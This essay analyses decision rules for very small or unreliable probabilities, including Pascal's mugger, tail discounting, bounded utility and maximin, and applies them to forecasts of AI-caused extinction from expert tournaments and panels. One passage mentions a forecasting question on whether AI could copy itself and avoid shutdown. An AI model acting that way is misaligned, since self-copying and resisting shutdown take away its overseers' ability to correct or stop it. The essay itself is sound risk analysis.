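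Wilkinson's favourite argument depends on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Almost all decision theorists agree that a dominating option is better. Now suppose a donor cares about the total value of the world, past and present, and is very unsure how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty is wide enough, a long shot can dominate a safe option that it wouldn't dominate otherwise. But if the donor learned exactly how well people lived there, the uncertainty would disappear, and a donor who opposes fanaticism would prefer the safe option again. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to choose the long shot while knowing in advance that any possible discovery would reverse the choice.

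Russell (2021) argues in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the principles behind these arguments lead to contradictions. The distant galaxy example relies on separability, the idea that adding the same faraway events to two options can't change which is better. Let W be the St Petersburg gamble. Let X and Y each have the same odds as W but save one fewer life, so they save 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is better than either X or Y. By separability, W here together with the same result in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

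Russell then links the gambles with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X saves one life and Y saves one fewer than twice the number W saves. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each keep their original odds, but together they always save exactly twice as many lives as W, which is what two copies of W would save. If only the number of lives matters, neither combination can be better, so separability must be false for some gambles. A version restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent and still supports fanaticism, but Russell asks what reason there could be to believe it that wouldn't also support the unrestricted version, which fails.

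The Indus Valley argument has a worse problem, because fanatics violate its central principle themselves. They must hold that some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. Suppose there are two independent gambles of this kind, one slightly better than the other. A fanatic prefers the better gamble, but would rather have the other one, still unplayed, than any result the better one could produce. So fanatics, too, can know in advance that learning the better gamble's result would reverse their choice, whatever that result was.

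Russell finds all the remaining consistent views very strange and thinks it premature to be confident in any of them, so he doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. But his results remove much of the advantage Wilkinson claimed for fanaticism, because people who accept it and people who reject it must both give up attractive principles. That makes it reasonable to look for a less extreme rule and to ask what we would have to give up to accept it.

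### Ignoring small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a modern version. A person who sets the threshold at one in a million ignores the one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers, however much the mugger promises.

The usual defence of maximising expected value is that people who do it fare best on average over a long enough series of choices. Monton replies that each of us lives only once, and nobody lives long enough to have much chance of winning a one-in-a-billion bet. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for choices about one's own life, but he thinks it has less in morality, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If they all take good long shots, some will succeed. His reply works best for long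 shots that succeed or fail independently, such as many separate research projects. It is weaker for positronium research, because every donation to it will fail if the universe has the wrong structure.

A serious flaw in the simplest version of discounting is that people could dismiss almost any risk by describing it in enough detail. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, and a disaster has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening but could come about in 20 equally likely ways. Each way has a chance of 1 in 2 million, so someone who checks them one by one ignores them all, and with them the disaster. The same can happen with other dangers, since a more careful description divides a danger into smaller pieces.

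Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying the threshold to outcomes ranked from worst to best, rather than to each separate story. Under this version, which they call tail discounting, a decision-maker ignores the most extreme one-in-a-million portion of probability at each end of the ranking, except to break ties. The 20 routes now count together because they lead to equally bad results, so the rule removes only a tenth of the disaster's probability.

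Tail discounting still produces an abrupt change at the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. The rule also allows some objectionable long shots, since a 1.1-in-a-million chance of a large enough payoff can still outweigh any sure good. Raising the threshold to exclude that gamble would also mean ignoring more ordinary dangers.

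It also matters which probability a person compares with the threshold. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a donation would lower it by one in a billion. The catastrophe itself is far too likely to ignore, so people who discount only improbable outcomes should count the donation's benefit in full. If they instead discount the tiny chance that the donation makes the difference, they should ignore it. Ignoring every such donation loses the combined benefit of many small contributions. Discounting only improbable outcomes keeps that benefit and still dismisses the mugger, because the outcome he describes is itself almost impossible. According to a summary of her paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting tiny probabilities is not enough to defeat longtermism.

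### Putting a limit on value

Another way to resist the mugger is to deny that value, or the utility used in decisions, can grow forever. Suppose the utility of a world containing *N* good lives is

*N* / (*N* + 10 billion).

This utility function approaches 1 as the number of lives, *N*, grows, but never reaches it. Starting from an empty world, a one-in-a-billion chance of creating any number of lives, however large, is worth at most one billionth. Creating ten lives for certain is worth about the same. Someone with this utility function would never give up more than about ten lives for that chance, whether it offered a trillion lives or 10⁵⁰.

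This rule keeps the standard mathematics of expected utility and doesn't need a sharp threshold. It also satisfies stochastic dominance and the principle about future discoveries that fanatics violate. On Russell's analysis, these are substantial advantages.

The drawback of capping utility is that the value of an act can depend on people it doesn't affect. If 90 billion good lives already exist elsewhere, the world is at 90% of its maximum utility. Each extra life then adds about a hundredth as much as it did in the empty world, but the most that a long shot can add is still a tenth of what it was. A one-in-a-billion chance of creating unlimited lives is now worth about a hundred lives for certain instead of ten. So to decide whether to save a given number of people here or take the gamble, we would have to know how many good lives there have been in other galaxies.

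Beckstead and Thomas give a stranger example. In a near-perfect society, historians have good evidence that the past was also wonderful, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past really was wonderful, the world's value is already close to the maximum, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, there is much more room for improvement. A rule intended to stop people from chasing unlikely possibilities can therefore lead them to choose an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone if it is false.

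A bounded utility function can also make people extremely cautious. With the formula above, someone expecting 10²⁴ future lives would give up 99.999% of them, leaving 10¹⁹, to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of having none. A bounded utility function therefore makes gambling for an astronomical future less attractive, but it can make protecting one that is already likely more attractive.

A limit on how bad things can get is harder to accept than a limit on how good they can get, because it would mean that once enough people were suffering, torturing a billion more would hardly matter. Limiting only the good side avoids this but leaves a person open to muggers who make threats.

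### Relying on stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposes a more permissive rule, under which an option is rational if and only if no available alternative stochastically dominates it. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second dominates the first because it offers the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of $2. Most real choices are harder to rank. Suppose the choice is between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving three. The first option gives a higher chance of saving at least one person, but the second gives a higher chance of saving at least two. Neither dominates, so the rule seems to permit either.

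Tarsney's main result is that uncertainty about the rest of the world changes this. Suppose a person cares about the total number of lives that go well and is unsure of that total by about a hundred in either direction, with the uncertainty following a two-sided exponential curve. Saving one person for certain gives a 50.5% chance of reaching at least the middle of the range. Taking a 50% chance of saving three gives a 50.7% chance, and it also gives a better chance of reaching every other total. The gamble now dominates, so the person must take it. It might still save nobody, but this hardly affects the chance of a low total when so much else is uncertain.

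The uncertainty has to be much wider to have this effect on a long shot. For a chance *p* of an enormous payoff to dominate a sure payoff *v*, the spread of the uncertainty must be roughly *v*/*p*. If the sure option saves one life, the spread must be about 10 lives for a 10% chance, 1,000 for a 0.1% chance, a billion for a one-in-a-billion chance and 10²⁰ for a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Making the payoff larger doesn't reduce these figures, so when the chance is small enough, the rule permits people to take the long shot but no longer requires it.

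That point depends on how uncertain we are about the universe. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney uses our ignorance about the number of inhabited planets to argue that the rule will often require us to take long shots at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much lower odds. If so, the rule is much closer to expected value than to Monton's threshold, and it permits refusal mostly in cases like Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰.

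Tarsney's rule gives little guidance to people who care only about the lives in front of them. Without background uncertainty, it lets them choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. For people who care about the total across the universe, what they should do on Earth depends on their ignorance about distant planets. Russell also calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because the rule lets a person refuse an extreme long shot but gives them no grounds to say that accepting it would be worse.

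### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets cautious people give the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)],

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of saving 100 people is worth 25 lives for certain instead of 50.

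Risk-weighting makes long shots less attractive but does not prevent fanaticism. If the function *r*, which converts probabilities into weights, squares them, a one-in-a-billion chance gets a weight of 10⁻¹⁸. The payoff then has to be a billion times larger than an expected-value maximiser would require, but there is always a payoff that large unless utility has a limit. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives would still be worth as much as saving 10 billion lives for certain. If *r* instead gives almost no weight to probabilities below a threshold, the result is roughly tail discounting.

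If extinction is the worst outcome, a risk-averse person has more reason to prevent it. Raising the chance of survival from 99.9% to 100% raises the weight they give survival from 99.8% to 100%, twice the increase in an expected-value calculation. But the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that risk aversion can favour hastening extinction, because a long future might contain enormous suffering, which could be worse than extinction.

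Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +40, but its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, so a person who follows the rule should prefer extinction. If the chance of the bad future is only 10%, the risk-weighted value of survival is +62, so the rule favours survival. However, if the bad future is ten times as bad as the good one is good, even a 5% chance of it makes extinction preferable under the rule. Expected value would also favour extinction in that case if the chance were above about 9%. Anyone who appeals to caution as a reason to prevent extinction therefore needs a view about how likely a terrible future is. Many people will take the conclusion as evidence against using this rule, or against judging the future only by its total happiness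 and suffering.

### The rules at 10%, 0.1% and one in a billion

Someone unsure which rule is right can't simply average them. If people treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, even a 1% credence in a theory with unlimited value makes their overall preferences reckless, because that theory outweighs all the others when the stakes are large enough. Beckstead and Thomas present this as a problem for averaging. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true, but a slight change in how likely each theory seems can then reverse a decision.

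The choice between rules matters less when the probabilities are larger. Suppose a single danger threatens to kill all eight billion people now alive, and a precaution would remove it completely at the cost of some lives. The table shows the largest number of lives worth giving up, using the same threshold, utility function and risk function as in the earlier examples and counting only people alive today:

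| Rule | Risk of 10% | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 800 million | 8 million | 8 |
| Ignoring probabilities below one in a million | 800 million | 8 million | 0 |
| Bounded utility | 1.3 billion | 14 million | 14 |
| Risk-weighting | 1.5 billion | 16 million | 16 |

The cutoff under Tarsney's rule depends on how wide the background uncertainty is. If it is much wider than eight billion lives, the rule requires the precaution whenever the cost is well below the expected-value figure. If it is narrower, people may refuse in more cases.

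When the risk is 10% or 0.1%, the four rules in the table differ by no more than a factor of two. Estimates of what it costs to reduce AI risk vary by much more than that, so someone who puts the risk anywhere in this range doesn't need to decide which rule is right. At one in a billion, discounting gives a completely different answer from the other rules. The rules also diverge if we count 10²⁴ future lives, even when the risk is high, because expected value then grows with the stakes while bounded utility hardly changes.

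The results also differ for a person who can only slightly reduce a large risk. If the danger is 10% and an act would lower it by one in a billion, expected value justifies giving up about 9 lives for that reduction, bounded utility 16 and risk-weighting 18. Discounting tiny probabilities also gives 9 if the threshold applies to outcomes, but zero if it applies to the difference the act makes.

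## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Expected value, discounting, bounded utility and risk-weighting all need a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction that is reliable enough for governments to act on. They largely agree that people can sensibly give probabilities to events that have never happened, and they don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts. They object that the published figures are guesses and that policymakers mistake them for measurements.

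### Three ways to justify a probability

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

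A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a forecast of when human-level systems will arrive, based on the assumption that they need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics behind the asteroid estimate, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the systems.

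The remaining option is to trust someone with a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a record on events like this one, and that forecasts of rare events are very weak evidence of skill. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that showing this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

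Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. But nobody can collect a thousand resolved questions about events resembling AI extinction, so the conclusion still holds even though the figure of a trillion is misleading.

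Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, where many people worry about extinction. Their third reason is less convincing. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so they say an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But they say in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, and the average is the right figure for calculating an expected value.

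### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters answer that policymakers have to judge the risk somehow, and that a numerical estimate is easier to challenge than a verbal one. Calling the risk "negligible" is also a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay reasonably asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. They could have made the weaker, more defensible claim that the evidence doesn't justify restrictions.

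Changes in a forecast can also be useful even if no single figure deserves much trust. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. But those forecasters had a steady supply of relevant news, and it is less obvious what news should change an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI.

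Probability estimates can also confuse people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the label only for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower.

Another commenter on their essay raised a problem that matters more for policy. A forecast of catastrophe usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were certain that a planned mission would deflect it, they would put the chance of an impact at about zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Similarly, someone who puts AI risk at 1% because they expect strict regulation has not given a reason to oppose regulation. To use the number, a government would need to know what the forecaster assumed it would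 do.

### A tournament and a long argument

The most careful attempt to collect estimates is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts on AI or other dangers and 80 were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They made their own forecasts, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good explanations. Nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The estimates of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were:

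| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that participants sought evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more as an embarrassing result became less likely. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

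There are reasons to distrust both medians. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have been more worried than most people in their fields. The superforecasters doubted that very capable AI would arrive soon. When they were asked to suppose that it would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction more than quadrupled, to about 1%. Wording can also matter a lot. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and changed the examples.

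Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussions.

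The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so this 250-fold difference does not measure how much experts in general disagree. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists suggested the concerned experts. The study is better evidence about why the disagreement lasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of it. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

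The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether there will be time to respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to consider a poor guide to the future.

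Participants then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them in a way that theory had not, and the concerned group said that years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that almost no evidence could change people's estimates, since some evidence could, though apparently not by much before 2030.

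### Checking the forecasters' record

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups' clearest mistake was underestimating AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had expected too much progress in climate technology, so they did not always underestimate change.

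These results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The institute found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. The tests also concern how quickly AI becomes capable, whereas the groups mostly disagree about whether capable AI would kill people. The results are a good reason to distrust a low estimate of the risk if it depends on slow progress, but not if it depends on AI being easy to control.

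*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, larger panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer questions every month. Narayanan co-wrote the paper. This is consistent with his essay, since he and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects.

In May and June 2026 the panel also considered catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years:

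| AI progress up to 2030 | Disaster by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can't be compared with the tournament's 3%, because a disaster can kill 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. They do show that much of the uncertainty about the danger comes from uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. Pessimists and optimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one this large could happen.

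The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts made nine months apart and finds that both groups came to expect a larger impact from AI by 2040. The superforecasters, who had expected less, moved about twice as far as the experts. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a test had already put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on this measure.

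Survey results sometimes differ because the surveys define "catastrophe" differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is much higher than the panel's 1% by 2030, but the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in this study is not a 10% chance of extinction.

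Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no group has earned the trust that people give an insurer's tables, but most of the medians for extinction or existential catastrophe lie between 0.1% and 25%. None is near the one-in-a-billion level at which the main decision rules begin to give completely different answers. The true risk could still lie outside that range, since these groups may all share the same errors. But a sceptic who treats the risk as one in a billion is making a much more confident claim than the sceptical superforecasters did, many of whom thought their own figures were worryingly high.

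### Belief, Plausibility and the half-seen die

If a single probability doesn't show how little the forecaster knows, we can ask for more than one number. Lohn (2026) explains how with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. You have seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. What should you expect when someone rolls it?

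If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you have to give a probability, you might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and say 1/3. The difference between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die you haven't seen.

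Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to one: the certainty that the event will happen (C), the certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is

*p* = C / (C + N).

Suppose two experts both say that the chance of AI catastrophe is 25%. One has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The formula gives 0.25/1 for the first and 0.001/0.004 for the second, both of which equal 25%.

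| | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know the odds as well as we know the odds of drawing a heart from a pack of cards. If so, more research would be a waste of money, and a government should prepare for a one-in-four risk. The second expert has hardly any evidence either way. If research turned just a tenth of the unknown part into evidence against catastrophe, the triplet would be about [0.001, 0.103, 0.896] and the probability would fall to 1%. If that tenth became evidence for catastrophe instead, the probability would rise to 97%. A policymaker who hears the second expert therefore has a strong reason to pay for research and avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse.

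The same idea could explain part of the gap between the institute's two groups. If sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and concerned experts held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe, but the sceptics' probability would be 0.1% and the concerned experts' 25%. They would disagree only about how good the evidence *against* catastrophe is. Lohn doesn't think this explains the whole gap, because the concerned group also offered positive reasons to expect disaster. But nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each source.

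The method has its own problems. Its formula for probability ignores the unknown part, but there are other ways to treat it. Splitting it evenly between catastrophe and safety would give a probability of about 50% for the second triplet. Plausibility is also close to 100% for anything that nobody has investigated, so a high figure may reflect missing research more than danger.

Combining several experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn considers one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both have some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, something closer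 to an average makes more sense, which gives about 17% when neither triplet includes any ignorance. Most AI experts know the same arguments, so shared evidence seems a much more realistic assumption.

Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results, and that people have less practice estimating Belief than probability. His main recommendation doesn't depend on those rules. He wants policymakers who ask for the probability of a disaster to also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

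### Choosing without a probability

Some decision rules need no probabilities. Decision theorists developed them for what they now call deep uncertainty, in which nobody can justify a single probability for the outcomes. The best known, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who followed maximin would behave absurdly. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane could crash, so maximin favours the dull job however safe flying is. But people die in traffic in New York too. Once we include that possibility, the worst outcome of both options is death, and maximin doesn't favour either.

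Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, proposed a less gloomy rule that takes account of the best outcome as well. The decision-maker chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

*w* × (best outcome) + (1 − *w*) × (worst outcome).

A weight of zero gives maximin. Any other weight expresses some optimism, but the rule gives no guidance on choosing the weight and ignores every outcome between the best and the worst.

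Most governments handle this problem with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow action against serious possible harm before anyone proves that the harm is likely. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions require anyone who wants to do something new to prove that it is safe.

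The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may lead to more coal burning, which also kills people. Someone who thinks the principle gives clear advice has usually noticed only one of the risks. Sunstein still accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. Under this rule, a government that can't assign probabilities may guard against the worst case, provided it considers the precaution's costs and any new risks it creates.

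The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin as a precautionary rule, but only under conditions that he takes mostly from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the outcome maximin guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes wizards and Pascal's mugger. Maximin looks silly in Harsanyi's example because the first two conditions are not met. We have good statistics on plane crashes, and the better job matters a great deal to the person choosing.

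AI plausibly meets the first condition and, for many people, the third. The second is doubtful, because someone who expects AI to prevent a large share of deaths from disease cares about the gains. Maximin also has to guarantee an acceptable outcome, which it can't do if the precaution itself may end in catastrophe.

### Big bang, low bar

Price's "big bang, low bar" principle, that worse dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities, falls somewhere between these rules and expected value. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, and he thinks the editors could not possibly have met it when leading AI researchers disagreed with them.

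He uses aviation to show how low the bar should be. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. He suggests this as a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, removing a one-in-10-million chance that everyone dies is worth about $340 million. That would pay for a serious inquiry and a good deal of research, but it falls far short of the cost of a general halt to AI development.

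Price also considers the objection that there are no objective probabilities for AI risk. He answers that there were none for *Challenger* either, at least not from large trials, and that decisions about risk often rest on rough expert judgement. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost three centuries and expect to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68, much closer to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

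The engineers' judgement was therefore good, but the case supports Price's argument less than he suggests. Richard Feynman, the physicist who questioned those engineers after the accident, noted that about 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The engineers had a reference class, while the managers' figure had no basis in experience. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the same case as a warning against precise numbers that nobody can explain.

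Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict AI, who must justify their estimates because they use a high estimate as the reason for limiting everyone else's freedom. Their argument rests on the harm done by a false positive, whereas Price's rests on the harm done by a false negative. Neither argument can settle the matter alone if both kinds of error could be catastrophic.

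### When restriction is also dangerous

Suppose that restricting AI might prevent a catastrophe but might also cause one, for instance by letting a careless developer in another country take the lead. To see what the rules recommend, we can assign values of 0 to the world without advanced AI, 10 to the full benefits of AI, 4 to the smaller benefits of restricted AI, and −1,000 to catastrophe. The pattern doesn't depend on these invented numbers.

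| | Catastrophe unless we restrict AI | Catastrophe only if we restrict AI | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI | 4 | −1,000 | 4 |
| Don't restrict AI | −1,000 | 10 | 10 |

Without the middle column, maximin would favour restriction, because its worst outcome would be 4. With the middle column, the worst outcome is −1,000 in both rows, so maximin favours neither option. Hurwicz's rule favours not restricting AI whenever the best outcome has any weight above zero, because the worst outcomes are equal and the best outcome is 10 without restriction and 4 with it. The rule would favour this even if restriction were a thousand times more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which makes it a poor rule for this choice. "Big bang, low bar" gives us reason to take both dangers seriously but no way to decide which one to accept.

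Adding a modest option such as compulsory safety tests doesn't help either. Catastrophe could still happen with the tests in place, so the worst outcome in the new row would also be −1,000.

An advocate of restriction would find it hard to remove the middle column by arguing that its danger is unrealistic while insisting that a speculative loss of control is realistic. A critic who emphasises that column would also find it hard to dismiss the danger of AI, because a careless developer winning the race is catastrophic only if AI is dangerous.

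To go further, we have to compare how likely the columns are, but we don't need a precise probability. Suppose we accept any figure from 0.1% to 25% for the chance of catastrophe without restriction, and think that restriction would halve it. We can calculate each option's expected value across that range and compare the lowest results. The lowest expected value is about −122 with restriction and about −243 without it, so a cautious person should restrict. If restriction would instead double the risk, its lowest expected value is −498, and a cautious person should not restrict.

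The answer depends on whether restriction makes catastrophe more or less likely, and none of the surveys above included that question. Respondents would still be guessing, but the guess might be easier because there is some evidence about how companies respond to rules and how far behind the less careful developers are.

Someone who prefers ordinary expected value would reach a more moderate conclusion. With these payoffs and a policy that halves the risk, restriction is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1.2%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below that threshold and the AI experts' 3% is above it, so their disagreement matters for this policy, though it may not for a less burdensome one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across many estimates of the risk and are worth having even if it is negligible. The commenter who questioned their confidence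 reasonably added that the policies should also do well if the risk is high. A policy chosen only because it is useful when the risk is low could be much too weak otherwise.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials worried that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind argues that this principle shaped the war on terror, including the decision to invade Iraq. Inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons that the United States had given as its main reason for invading.

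A 1% chance of nuclear terrorism is a very good reason to act. Intelligence agencies should investigate it, and governments should secure nuclear material and watch the people who know how to use it. But they should not respond as if the threat were certain. A war does enormous harm whether or not the threat is real, so a government that starts one over a 1% threat has a 99% chance of doing that harm for nothing.

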